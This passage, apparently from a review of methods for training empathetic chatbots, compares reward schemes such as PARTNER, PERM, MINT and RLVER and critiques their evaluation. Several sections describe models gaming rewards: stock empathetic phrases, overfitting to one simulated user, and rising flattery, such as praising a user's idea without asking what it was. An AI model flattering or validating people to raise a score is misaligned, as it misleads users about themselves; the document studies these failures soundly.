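|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 4.48 | 1.95 | 1.92 | 2.34 |
| LEMPEx | 3.76 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| LEMPEx without the four losses | 3.55 | 1.88 | 1.52 | 1.76 |
| MIME | 3.00 | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.22 |

The four losses seem to help, especially with asking questions. LEMPEx expressed emotion slightly more openly than the human listeners did, but remained well behind them on interpretation. To a user still heartbroken over a father's death, it wrote, "I'm sorry to hear that. It's so hard to lose a friend." The researchers rated that reply "High" for interpretation, although it mistook the father for a friend.

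The interpretation scale also has an odd effect when applied to a machine. When a user complained that the dog had eaten their food, LEMPEx generated the reply "That happens to me." This might be true of a human listener, but LEMPEx has had no such experience.

### What people mimic

MIME's assumption is based on research into how people imitate one another's emotions. *Emotional Mimicry as Social Regulation* (Hess and Fischer, 2013) reviewed 40 such studies, most of which measured facial muscles while people looked at happy or angry faces. People smiled more at smiles and frowned more at frowns. But a frown can also mean sadness, concentration or bewilderment, and the few studies of fear and disgust found little sign of the movements specific to those emotions. Hess and Fischer concluded that people copy whether an expression is positive or negative, not the particular emotion, which gives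 MIME's two groups better support than intuition alone.

People don't copy positive and negative expressions equally. In a field study that Hess and Fischer cite, 53% of smiles got a smile back, but only 7% of frowns got a frown. The relationship also seems to matter. People sometimes smile at a rival's pain, and in one experiment they copied anger only when it was clearly directed at a common foe. If someone glares at you, you may get angry too, but then you are reacting to their anger rather than sharing it. Fischer and Hess (2017), in *Mimicking emotions*, therefore count a matching expression as mimicry only if it rests on a shared understanding of the other person's emotion.

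The evidence is mixed on whether people copy emotions more when a member of their own group shows them. In *Mimicry of ingroup and outgroup emotional expressions*, Sachisthal, Sauter and Fischer (2016) tried to replicate a finding that people do this for negative emotions when the group is an ethnic one. Their participants copied only happiness, and group membership made no difference, though the researchers suspected that their study design caused these results. In a doctoral thesis, Murteira combined 21 studies with 1,686 participants in total and found that people copied anger more from members of their own group, but found no such difference for happiness, fear, disgust or sadness.

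People can also share an emotion without copying its expression. In an experiment reported in *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation*, participants felt the emotion shown by both happy and angry faces but mimicked only the happy ones. All these studies concern faces, which people can copy within a second, so they are only a rough guide to written replies.

### Where matching goes wrong

If a user writes, "You useless bot, you've lost my booking again," an angry reply would match the emotion and make things worse. If the user is furious with a landlord who kept their deposit, "That's infuriating" may be welcome because it sides with the user against the landlord. But if the user adds that they are on their way to the landlord's house, a calm reply is safer. The label could be "angry" in all three cases, so choosing a reply also requires working out whom the user is angry with and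 what they might do next.

A cheerful message can hide despair. Suppose a user writes, "Feeling so light today! I've given away my records and written to everyone I love." The reply "That's wonderful!" would match the user's tone, but giving away possessions and saying goodbye can be warning signs of suicide, and a good reply would ask directly about suicide. The model could recognise the expressed emotion correctly and still be badly wrong about the user's state.

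A user might boast, "I made the new guy cry in front of the whole office. Best day ever." A delighted reply would join in the cruelty. *Facial Mimicry and Emotion Consistency* includes a similar objection to automatic mimicry in people: we should not return a smile when the reasons for it are bad. Reflective listening avoids this problem because, as SAMHSA advises, a counsellor can show understanding without agreeing. The reply "You enjoyed having that power over him" acknowledges the user's pleasure without sharing or praising it.

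### When mirroring is evidence of understanding

A program that only sorted messages into good and bad news could produce a condolence for someone whose dog had died. Changing the facts but keeping the sad words would show that it didn't understand the situation. Given "The dog that bit my son died this morning", it would still reply "I'm so sorry for your loss". A model that understood the message might infer that the user was relieved, or ask how the son was.

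A specific guess about a person's feelings is better evidence of understanding than a safe one. Almost anyone sharing bad news would accept "That must be hard", whereas "putting his things away would feel like getting rid of him" could easily be wrong. A model might make one such guess correctly by luck, but to do so regularly, it would need information about the person beyond whether the news was good or bad.

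The owner's correction tests the model further. Once the model learns that the daughter is the one who can't let go, it should stop comforting the owner about the dog's bed and start helping with the daughter. MIME and LEMPEx had little chance to learn this, because their training compared each reply with a human one and ignored how the user responded to the model's replies. Majumder and colleagues also found that LEMPEx's retrieval system worked poorly in longer conversations, often returning the same example replies it had found for the user's first message.

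## Rewarding replies that read as empathetic

MIME and LEMPEx learned to match human replies, whereas reinforcement learning lets a model try out its own. But someone has to decide what makes a reply empathetic and find a way to measure that automatically.

### EPITOME and PARTNER

Sharma and colleagues had to make that decision when they rated human peer supporters in 2020. Their scale, EPITOME, gives a reply up to two points for each of three things. These are their examples of replies to someone who is about to have an anxiety attack:

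| Part of the scale | What it covers | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | The supporter's own warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | An understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Questions about things the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

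The total runs from 0 to 6. Advice alone scores 0, however useful. The condolence for the dog might get 4 points, 2 for saying sorry and 2 for calling the news heartbreaking. The advice about the bed might get only 1, for acknowledging that seeing it could hurt.

On TalkLife, the peer-support site that supplied most of the data, strongly empathetic replies generally got 45% more likes than replies with no empathy. Strong explorations, however, got 44% fewer likes and 47% more replies, which makes sense because people tend to answer questions. Combining the three parts into one total hides this difference.

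To score replies automatically, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers that took both the seeker's post and the reply as input. Removing the post lowered accuracy on TalkLife by only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points, though F1, averaged so that rare scores count as much as common ones, fell by up to 4.2 points. The classifiers could therefore score most replies correctly without the post. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a similar finding by Lee and colleagues that models scoring empathy tend to ignore the speaker's context. Such a classifier might give "This must be terrifying" the top score even if the person had said they felt calm.

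Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, used the classifiers' scores as a reward. Their model, PARTNER, edits a peer supporter's draft by choosing where to insert or replace a sentence, writing the new sentence, and repeating this until it decides to stop. They first trained it to restore empathetic sentences that they had deleted from good replies, then applied reinforcement learning with this reward:

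$$r = r_e + 10\,r_f + 0.1\,r_c + 0.1\,r_m$$

$r_e$ is the change in the reply's EPITOME score. $r_f$ is fluency, the geometric mean of the probabilities the language model GPT-2 gives to the words. Despite its large weight, fluency contributes only 1.4 points at a typical word probability of 0.14. $r_c$ estimates whether the new sentence belongs with the rest of the reply.

The last term discourages stock phrases. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a model could seem to solve the task by adding "That must have been really hard for you" to everything. They therefore reward mutual information between the seeker's post $S$ and the rewritten reply $R$:

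$$r_m = 0.5\log p(R \mid S) + 0.5\log p(S \mid R)$$

The second half measures how well a model could guess the post from the reply. The advice about the bed makes the post easier to guess than the condolence does, which suggests only that something sad happened. This term rewards replies specific to the user, but it would also reward ELIZA's trick of repeating the user's message, which makes the post very easy to guess.

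PARTNER raised EPITOME scores by 1.64 points on average, compared with 1.21 for MIME. As with LEMPEx, the researchers measured this with the same classifier they used in training, so the gain may be inflated. Experts in clinical psychology also preferred PARTNER's rewrites, which is better evidence. But when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward like PARTNER's, its warmth score on EQ-Bench3 rose from 10.4 to 11.2 out of 20, while its overall score fell from 60.1 to 59.7 out of 100. The reward seems to have made the model's tone warmer without improving much else that the benchmark measures.

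### Scoring the model's account of the user

PERM, Wang and colleagues' own method, scores the model's analysis of the user as well as its reply. GPT-4o-mini gives four marks, which Wang and colleagues rescale to run from 0 to 1 and combine as

$$r = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}} + \frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}} + 0.5\,(r_{\text{bys}} - 1)$$

The resonation score, $r_{\text{res}}$, depends on whether the analysis identifies the user's emotion, its cause and what the user needs. The expression score, $r_{\text{exp}}$, covers the reply's tone and whether it suits the emotion. For the reception score, $r_{\text{rec}}$, the judge estimates how the user would feel on reading the reply. The last score, $r_{\text{bys}}$, is a bystander's rating for clarity and accuracy, with deductions for repetition or flattery.

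The fraction is a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply, so warm wording can't fully make up for misreading the user. Suppose the model attributes the dog owner's distress to the vet's bill and gets 0.25 for resonation, but writes a warm reply that gets 1 for expression and 0.75 for reception. The ordinary average would be 0.67, but the harmonic mean is 0.47.

Wang and colleagues call this evaluation bidirectional because it covers both supporter and seeker, but GPT-4o-mini simulates the seeker's reaction and no real seeker takes part. Human judges' ratings matched clients' own reports poorly in Barrett-Lennard's work, and simulated reactions may be no closer to what real seekers would report.

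In one example from Wang and colleagues, an imagined mother called Emily writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The reply they prefer suggests that such moments can be a little bittersweet, and Emily answers that she is worn out and needed comfort, though her first message doesn't mention being tired. Under the scoring guide, a reply that misses the "fatigue under the surface calm" shows weak resonation. This may reward insight, but it may also train a model to find distress in people who are content.

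Much of PERM's 6.5-point gain on EQ-Bench3 came from the resonation mark, which scores the analysis. The trained model scored 66.6 with all the marks in place and 62.3 without that one. Removing the expression mark only lowered the score to 66.2. Removing the bystander penalty made replies warmer but lowered the overall score to 64.9. RLVER, a model trained to improve a simulated user's mood, scored 61.8.

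Wang and colleagues also asked 68 people to compare replies. On the everyday conversations in EmpatheticDialogues, participants chose PERM's replies as more empathetic than the untrained model's 62.5% of the time. They chose PERM's over those of a model trained with a general-purpose reward exactly half the time, so the study found no advantage in empathy there from rewarding empathy specifically. On EQ-Bench3's harder scenarios, they preferred PERM to the general-purpose model in two thirds of comparisons.

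Kardia-R1 also has to describe the user before replying. In *Kardia-R1*, Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2025) trained the model on conversations that GPT-4o generated from the profiles of 671 real people. A third of the reward is for using the required format, a third for giving the correct emotion label, and a third for a judge model's marks on relevance, fluency, empathy, consistency with a persona, and safety. Reinforcement learning added very little to supervised fine-tuning. In the 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuning raised GPT-5-mini's empathy rating of the model from 2.59 to 3.74, and reinforcement learning raised it to 3.79. Emotion accuracy rose from 9.5% to 66.4% with fine-tuning, then to 66.5% with reinforcement learning.

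The gains don't all carry over to other tests. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) retested PERM and Kardia-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three judge models. PERM beat the untrained model on EQ-Bench3 under every judge, by 2.8 to 6.5 points. On EMPA, which evaluates support over whole conversations, PERM scored below the untrained model under two of the three judges, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had trained it on single replies. Kardia-R1 scored below the untrained model on both tests under all three judges.

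### EmoLLM

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EmoLLM*, drew on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how people evaluate events against their goals, needs and ability to cope. Their model can write out a chain of reasoning before it replies:

$$(\text{facts, needs}) \rightarrow \text{appraisal} \rightarrow \text{emotion} \rightarrow \text{strategy} \rightarrow \text{reply}$$

The strategy also draws directly on the facts, needs and appraisal. For the dog's owner, the facts are that the dog died this morning and its things are still around. The owner may need time, and may see facing the belongings today as too much. The emotion is grief, and a sensible strategy is to remove the pressure to decide.

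Zhang and colleagues first trained the model to imitate reasoning chains written by a stronger model, then trained it in conversations with a simulated user. After each reply, the model takes the user's role and predicts how the user's needs, appraisals and emotions will change. A judge model scores the prediction for plausibility and consistency with the conversation. It also scores factual reliability and the quality of the reasoning chain, and deducts points for unnecessary reasoning. Another reward depends on how the user's emotions are predicted to change over the whole conversation.

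A prediction can be plausible even when the reply is bad, for example if the model insulted the dog's owner and predicted that the owner would be hurt. This reward therefore encourages foresight but leaves kindness to the other rewards. The formula for this reward also doesn't compare the prediction with what the simulated user writes next, which would be a more demanding test.

In role-play based on EmpatheticDialogues, EmoLLM raised the empathic appropriateness score from 3.84 to 4.92, compared with 4.28 for PERM. Prompting the untrained model to use the chain gave 4.10. EmoLLM's gain was smaller in technical support conversations, where the score rose from 3.41 to 3.71 and PERM reached 3.64.

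### Repeating the same supportive moves

A model can write replies that each score well while taking the same approach every time. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, looked for this by labelling sentences with ten supportive moves: advice, offers of help, emotional expression, encouragement, information, paraphrasing, questions, reappraisal (suggesting another way to see the situation), self-disclosure and validation. They then measured "stickiness", the probability that a move used in one turn appears again in the supporter's next turn:

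$$P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1})$$

The figure was 0.50 to 0.56 for three language models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B-Chat, all several generations old) and 0.27 for human supporters. The models gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and asked questions in 25–34%, while the human supporters asked questions in 42% of theirs.

Standard similarity measures mostly compare words or overall meaning, so they can miss a move repeated in different words. BERTScore, which compares meaning, was almost the same for people (0.865) and models (0.858–0.860). But the overlap in two-word phrases between consecutive turns was four to five times as high for models as for people, so Zhan and colleagues go too far in describing the repetition as invisible to standard measures. This overlap doesn't show which moves the models were repeating, though.

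Length complicates the comparison because longer replies can repeat more moves by chance. Human replies averaged 21 words and used about two different moves. A reply that used two of the ten moves at random would repeat each earlier move a fifth of the time, while a longer reply that used five would repeat it half the time. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because using a move in one turn made the models much more likely to use it in the next but had little effect on people.

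It is less clear how much users mind. In 69 conversations, people were less willing to use the system again when stickiness was higher ($\rho = -0.287$, $p = 0.017$). That was the only significant one of eight correlations between variety and satisfaction, so it could easily be chance.

### How MINT rewards a change of approach

Zhan and colleagues' training method, MINT, compares the mix of moves in a new reply with the mix in the supporter's previous turn. If $c_{t,k}$ is the number of sentences in turn $t$ that use move $k$, the share of that move is

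$$Q_t(k) = \frac{c_{t,k} + 0.1}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} c_{t,j} + 1}$$

The added 0.1 keeps unused moves from having a share of exactly zero. $P_{t-1}$ is the same calculation for the previous turn. The novelty score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes, capped at 5:

$$D = \min\left(\sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k)\log\frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)},\ 5\right)$$

Suppose the previous turn had two validating sentences and two advising ones. Validation and advice each get a share of $2.1/5 = 0.42$, and the other eight moves get $0.1/5 = 0.02$ each. The next reply has two validating sentences and two questions. Validation stays at 0.42 and adds nothing to the score, while questions rise to 0.42 and advice falls to 0.02:

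$$D = 0.42\log\frac{0.42}{0.02} + 0.02\log\frac{0.02}{0.42} \approx 1.22$$

Repeating the original mix would score 0. Replacing the validation too, with two paraphrasing sentences, would double the score to 2.44, and four questions would score 2.92. The formula therefore rewards dropping everything the supporter has just done, even if the user still needs some of it.

MINT adds this score to a quality reward from PsychoCounsel, a reward model trained on preferences between counselling replies. Before adding them, it rescales both to run from 0 to 1 within each group of eight candidate replies. It also marks down replies longer than 200 tokens. Zhan and colleagues write that this credits variety only when it is genuinely supportive, but their formula adds the two scores instead of multiplying them. Apart from the length penalty, the reply with the lowest quality reward in a group can therefore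 get the same total as the reply with the highest, if the first is the most novel in the group and the second is the least novel.

They trained two small Qwen3 models and tested them on 315 supporter turns. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, rated empathy from 1 to 5:

| Method | Empathy, 1.7B model | Stickiness, 1.7B model | Empathy, 4B model | Stickiness, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to respond empathetically | 3.60 | 0.51 | 3.75 | 0.57 |
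| Prompt listing moves already used | 3.89 | 0.40 | 3.78 | 0.40 |
| Quality reward only | 4.42 | 0.65 | 4.62 | 0.67 |
| Quality and novelty (main MINT version) | 4.54 | 0.51 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and range of moves within a reply | 3.56 | 0.86 | 3.49 | 0.86 |

Compared with the basic prompt, MINT raised empathy by an average of 25.3% across the two models. The quality reward alone raised it by about 23%, so novelty added little. Novelty did reduce repetition on the 4B model, where MINT cut stickiness by 26.3%. That model used about 4.7 different moves per reply both before and after training, so the drop didn't come from using fewer of them. On the 1.7B model, stickiness stayed at 0.51. The prompt listing earlier moves reduced repetition at least as much as MINT without any training, but its replies scored much lower for empathy.

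Rewarding a wide range of moves backfired. The models used nearly nine of the ten moves in each reply and started talking about themselves. The 4B model's self-focus rating rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5.

The empathy ratings should be read with some caution. The judge agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, but Zhan and colleagues checked this on the short human replies, whereas MINT's replies averaged about 170 words. The judge gave the human supporters 2.90, lower than its score for either untrained model. One supporter offered to sit on the couch with the other person, watch TV and drink wine. The move classifiers detected no supportive move in that offer, although their definition of offering help includes "Come stay with me for a while."

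A reply can also make these moves without being true or fair. "You're not overreacting" counts as validation even if the user is overreacting, so a model could score well while siding with someone who is in the wrong.

### Variety or adaptation

MINT's novelty score doesn't take the user into account. Suppose the dog's owner answers, "Putting the bed away helped. What should I do with his lead and bowls?" A good reply would give more advice, but the formula would score a question about the owner's childhood pets as more novel. The quality reward may favour the advice because it does take the conversation into account, but the novelty score would reduce that advantage.

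Zhan and colleagues' test can't show whether MINT adapts to the user. The model wrote each reply as the next turn in an existing conversation with a human supporter, so the user never responded to anything it wrote. In the sample replies they print, the stickiness figures compare the model with that supporter. If they calculated the main results the same way, the 26.3% drop means MINT repeated the supporter's last moves less often, not necessarily that it repeated itself less. A better test would keep the supporter's last turn fixed and vary the user's answer. A model that adapts would give more advice when the user asks for it and stop when the user says it isn't helping, whereas one that has only learned variety might ask a question both times.

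Huang and colleagues tried to reward adaptation directly with a method called CARE. Before each reply, one model reads the conversation and writes a new scoring guide, with criteria and weights for understanding the user, responding to their emotion and helping them move forward. A second model uses the guide to score the candidate replies. A reply with more advice could therefore earn full marks if the owner had just asked for it.

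Adapting the guide greatly improved scores on SentientBench, a test with simulated users. The full method scored 91.4, compared with 64.2 when the three weights were always equal and 41.6 when the criteria stayed the same. People with backgrounds related to psychology chose CARE's replies 51.5% of the time in a three-way comparison with RLVER and another trained model. But GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model trained without this method, scored 83.4 on EQ-Bench3, while CARE's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 76.4.

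CARE's guides are still an unreliable substitute for asking people. Huang and colleagues used them to score 166 pairs of replies for which human annotators had already chosen a favourite. The favourite scored higher in 59.4% of pairs, the same in 11.5% and lower in 29.1%.

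## Rewarding the improved mood of a simulated user

Most of the rewards above depend on a judge model's assessment of a reply. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) instead based the model's training reward on a simulated user's mood at the end of the conversation. The team, from the Chinese technology company Tencent, is not the one behind PERM. It presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

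### A user with a hidden wish

The simulated user comes from SAGE, a test for chatbots that largely the same team had described two months earlier in *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). To create a user, the team starts with an age, some character traits and three sentences that a person might say to a friend. A language model turns these into a persona with a name, job, hobbies and way of speaking, then writes a background story about the person's problem.

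The user's stated goal is a heart-to-heart talk. The user also has a hidden intention, which they may hint at but must not reveal. The eight intentions include getting practical advice, being praised, having someone share their feelings instead of just comforting them, and hearing that they did nothing wrong. The background also describes which kinds of reply will raise or lower this user's mood, which means much of the marking scheme exists before the conversation starts.

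After each reply, the language model playing the user (DeepSeek-V3 by default) writes down, in order, what the reply is meant to convey, whether that fits the hidden intention, what the user is thinking, how the user feels about the reply, and how much the emotion score should change, from −10 to +10. The score runs from 0 to 100. This analysis then goes into a second prompt, which produces the user's next message. The message sounds colder at a score of 30 than at 80. The conversation ends if the score reaches 100, when the user says thank you and goodbye, or if it falls very low.

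RLVER takes the score after the last reply, $e_T$, and divides it by 100:

$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}$$

"Emotion" is a slightly misleading name for this score, which the prompt defines as whether the user enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. Someone whose dog has died could enjoy a conversation a great deal and still be just as sad about the dog.

Zhang and colleagues show one simulated user's reactions to four chatbots. The user, whose mood score started at 40, said they had been going to a lot of events but something always felt missing. GPT-4o suggested that they might be looking for a deeper connection and asked what the missing piece could be, which raised the score to 50. OpenAI's o3 listed four possible "gaps" with exercises for each, and the score rose to 45. DeepSeek-R1 claimed to have had a similar feeling and recommended noticing what makes the user's heart race, and the score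 fell to 35. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its own knowledge base, and the score fell to 30. The user replied that the analogy sounded impressive but they needed more. These reactions are believable, and a judge that only counted warm phrases would probably have missed some of the differences.

### From 40 to 80

Suppose DeepSeek-V3 plays the owner of the dog that died this morning. She is reserved and lives alone, and her mood score starts at 40. Her hidden intention is for someone to share her feelings. She writes that she doesn't know what to do with the dog's things, and the model being trained suggests putting his bed in a cupboard for a month. That answers her question, but she is scripted to feel brushed off by practical tips, so her score drops to 36.

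The model remarks that the house must sound wrong without him, which raises her mood score to 46. She says that she listened for his claws on the kitchen floor at breakfast, and the model asks about their mornings together (55). When she mentions that she hasn't told anyone at work, it guesses that she is afraid of hearing "it was only a dog" (65). A stock line about always being there for her adds 5 points (70). Finally, the model says that she can leave the bed where it is for as long as she likes, because it is still his, and her score reaches 80. The conversation earns a reward of 0.8. No reply can add more than 10 points, so getting from 40 to 80 takes at least four replies.

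With GRPO, the model makes four attempts at each scenario. If the other three end at 60, 40 and 20, the rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. These match the scores in the earlier example with single replies, so GRPO again gives the attempts +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, but each number now applies to every reply in a conversation. The update makes all six replies in the best attempt more likely, including the stock line and the advice that lowered the owner's mood by 4 points. It also makes the replies in the third attempt less likely, although her mood was no worse at the end of that attempt than at the start.

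Each attempt is scored only relative to the others. If the four attempts had ended at 95, 90, 85 and 80, the conversation that raised her mood from 40 to 80 would have come last and received −1.34. With PPO, which Wang and colleagues also tried, the model makes only one attempt per scenario, so there is no such ranking.

### What the training changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios and tested it on another 100. They capped conversations at ten turns according to the main text, but eight according to the appendix. The Sentient Benchmark score is the average final emotion score on the SAGE test scenarios. The team also built a casual chat test in which the simulated users either wanted to talk about an interest or waited for the model to keep the conversation going.

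| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Users who reached 100 | Users who ended below 10 | Casual chat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 37.8 |
| Trained with PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 53.4 |
| Trained with PPO, thinks first | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 62.1 |
| Trained with GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 49.2 |
| Trained with GRPO, thinks first | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 53.0 |
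| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 79.9 | 51% | 4% | 80.9 |

The best version nearly matched GPT-4o on emotional support but scored almost 19 points below it in casual chat. It improved by 66 points on emotional support but only 24 in casual chat. A general gain in social skill would probably have narrowed both gaps, so the model seems to have learned mostly how to handle the kind of conversation it trained on.

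The training had little effect on unrelated abilities. The best version's score went from 77.8 to 76.6 on a mathematics test, from 26.7 to 28.0 on a coding test and from 70.4 to 68.6 on a test of following instructions.

Two of the versions had to write private notes on the user's feelings and a strategy before each reply, and got no reward if they left the notes out. Writing notes raised the score by 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. Elsewhere in the paper, the GRPO version with notes scores 77.7 instead of 72.0, so the exact gap between the two algorithms is uncertain. A judge model rated the PPO version with notes higher for empathy and insight, while the version without notes did better at proposing solutions.

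Thinking about the user may have made the replies more empathetic, but the two prompts also differed in other ways. The prompt without thinking told the model that friendly replies are usually brief and casual and use plenty of interjections, which may be poor advice for talking to someone in distress.

Training with a more demanding simulated user produced worse models, although the researchers had expected that it might produce better ones. This user revealed less about itself, and its mood improved only when a reply addressed its hidden intention. It reacted well to 33.1% of a set of supportive replies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary user. On the ordinary benchmark, the model that thinks before replying scored 66.4 after training with the harder user, compared with 79.2 after training with the ordinary one. The model that doesn't think first scored 19.8 instead of 61.7. Both also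 did worse than their normally trained counterparts when tested with the harder user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a weak model rarely pleased this user, so the model got too little feedback to learn from.

That explanation is reasonable. However, according to the paper's appendix, the ordinary user may respond well to general encouragement even if the reply misses the hidden intention. The best model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 with the harder user, so some of the original score may have come from encouragement that would suit almost anyone.

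### What "verifiable" means

In mathematics, a reward is verifiable when a program can compare the model's answer with the correct one. Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores verifiable because the simulated user works out each change in score by following set reasoning steps, based on its persona, history and goals. A person can read those steps and see why a score fell, an advantage over a reward model that outputs only a number. But there is no correct answer to check the score against. DeepSeek-V3 writes both the reasons and the number, so if it misjudges how such a person would feel, both will be wrong.

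The score also depends heavily on which model plays the user. Zhang and colleagues tested the same ten chatbots with four different models playing the user. The average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3, 58.3 with Gemini 2.5, 63.9 with the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 and 64.8 with GPT-4o. Manual checks showed that GPT-4o rewarded surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!", whereas DeepSeek-V3 was stricter about comfort that ignored the causes of the problem. The chatbots' ranking changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. So the scores seem fairly good for comparing chatbots that weren't trained on them, but what a score of 80 means depends on which model plays the user.

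A further problem is that DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing. A model can learn to give replies that DeepSeek-V3 in particular scores highly, and a test with the same simulator would count that as empathy. In the tests of PERM described earlier, the model trained with RLVER scored 61.8 on EQ-Bench3 and the untrained model scored 60.1. The two scales aren't comparable, but a gain of 1.7 points looks very modest next to a sixfold rise on the Sentient Benchmark.

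Wang and colleagues offer three replies to these worries. One is that the scenarios vary, so a model can't succeed by exploiting a single preference. That variety rules out the crudest tricks, since a user who wants an analysis of a colleague's motives may react badly to praise. But the test users have the same eight hidden intentions as the training users, and DeepSeek-V3's preferences affect how all of them react.

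They also show that longer replies don't explain the gains. The PPO model that thinks before replying wrote less than its counterpart early in training, and its replies grew only after its scores had pulled ahead. This is good evidence that the model didn't raise its scores just by writing more, but it doesn't rule out flattery, which can be brief.

Zhang and colleagues' third reply is that SAGE scores correlate strongly (0.82) with the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire designed to find out whether clients felt understood. The figure comes from conversations between ten chatbots and simulated users in 100 scenarios. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3, rather than a client, complete the questionnaire by reading the simulated user's private thoughts and rating how well they fitted twelve statements from a short form of the inventory. DeepSeek-V3 had also written those thoughts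 and set the SAGE scores, so the high correlation shows that the model is consistent with itself. A useful simulator needs that consistency, but it doesn't show that a person would have felt the same.

A second correlation, of 0.79 with the quality of the conversation, has the same weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro came up with the three qualities to rate, and DeepSeek-V3 rated them.

Zhang and colleagues did run one check with people, in which four annotators read 100 conversation excerpts and said whether the user's score should go up or down. They agreed with the simulator 85.3% of the time on average, more often than they agreed with one another (78.5%). This supports the direction of the simulator's score changes, but not their size. The annotators also had the same information as the simulator, including the script describing what would please or upset the user, so their agreement may partly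 show that people and DeepSeek-V3 can follow the same script.

### The claim of genuine empathy

Wang and colleagues write that the reward steers the model "from shallow solutions to genuine empathy". Their main evidence is a count of the supportive strategies in its replies. In the PPO version that thinks before replying, "deep empathy" became more than eight times as common during training, and praise also became much more common. Advice stayed rare, but its average effect on the user's score went from clearly negative to positive, which suggests that the model improved at choosing when or how to give it.

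The label "deep empathy" covers more than its name suggests. One of its four strategies is inferring what the user has left unsaid, which is close to cognitive empathy. The others are restating the user's problem, agreeing by saying what one would do in the user's place, and telling a personal story. ELIZA could restate a problem. One example in the labelling guide recalls crying under the covers at school, which a language model would have to make up. DeepSeek-V3 also did the labelling.

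The instructions tell the model that it is chatting with a friend and is good at making friends feel better, and that its aim is to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. They don't mention understanding as a goal. Praise is a sensible way to pursue the stated aim. An increase in praise is what one would expect if the model were learning to please, though it doesn't prove that the empathy is fake.

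Wang and colleagues illustrate the trained model with a conversation that shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The user had proposed an idea at work, and the boss had cut them off and said that it lacked depth. The user's hidden intention was to receive sincere praise and support. The model recognised that the user felt publicly disrespected, and later that they needed encouragement more than a plan. These are good inferences about what the user wanted. The model told them that they had shown guts and that what they were doing was leadership. But it never asked what the idea was, so it could not know whether the boss had a point, and its praise did not depend on whether the idea was any good.

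### EIBench and credit for single replies

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses a simulated user but tracks two things instead of one: negative emotion, which the simulator's prompt calls anger, and the relationship, which it calls trust. Some of its 2,222 scenarios go beyond emotional support. In these, the user pressures the model to do something it shouldn't, or the model has to repair the damage from its own mistake or get to know a stranger.

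Each scenario sets a starting level, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure for both negative emotion and trust. Reaching the good outcome scores +1, ending at the starting level scores 0 and reaching the failure scores −1, with proportional scores in between. Suppose the dog's owner starts with negative emotion at 80, and a good outcome would be 30. If she ends at 55, halfway there, the score is +0.5. If her trust rises from 45 to 55 and the target is 85, the trust score is +0.25. The reward is the average of the two, 0.375. Even the full reward only requires her to be about as well as one could hope on the day her dog died, not happy.

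The method also addresses GRPO's habit of crediting a whole conversation equally. For each reply $\tau$, Zhu and colleagues calculate how far negative emotion $a$ fell and trust $t$ rose:

$$p_\tau = \frac{\Delta t_\tau - \Delta a_\tau}{200}$$

They subtract the conversation's average, $\bar{p}$, multiply the result by 15 and add it to the conversation's GRPO value:

$$A_\tau = A + 15\,(p_\tau - \bar{p})$$

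For example, a conversation of three replies might have a GRPO value of +1.34. The advice about the bed makes both measures worse by 4 points, the next reply improves both by 8 and the last improves both by 5. The values of $p_\tau$ are therefore −0.04, 0.08 and 0.05, with an average of 0.03. The resulting adjustments are −1.05, +0.75 and +0.30, which give the replies final values of 0.29, 2.09 and 1.64, so training now barely encourages the advice. The adjustments always add up to zero, so they move credit between replies without changing the conversation's overall value.

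Zhu and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.1 for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the earlier example of four conversations ending between 80 and 95, the lowest-scoring conversation would get an advantage of −0.75 instead of −1.34.

They trained two Qwen3 models with Qwen3-Max as the user, then tested them with other simulators and judges:

| Model | EIBench, Qwen3-Max as user | EIBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | SAGE | EQ-Bench3 |
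|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | −22.4 | −23.7 | 16.3 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | +22.4 | +16.6 | 28.7 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | +3.4 | +5.8 | 27.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | +28.7 | +18.9 | 39.6 | 84.5 |

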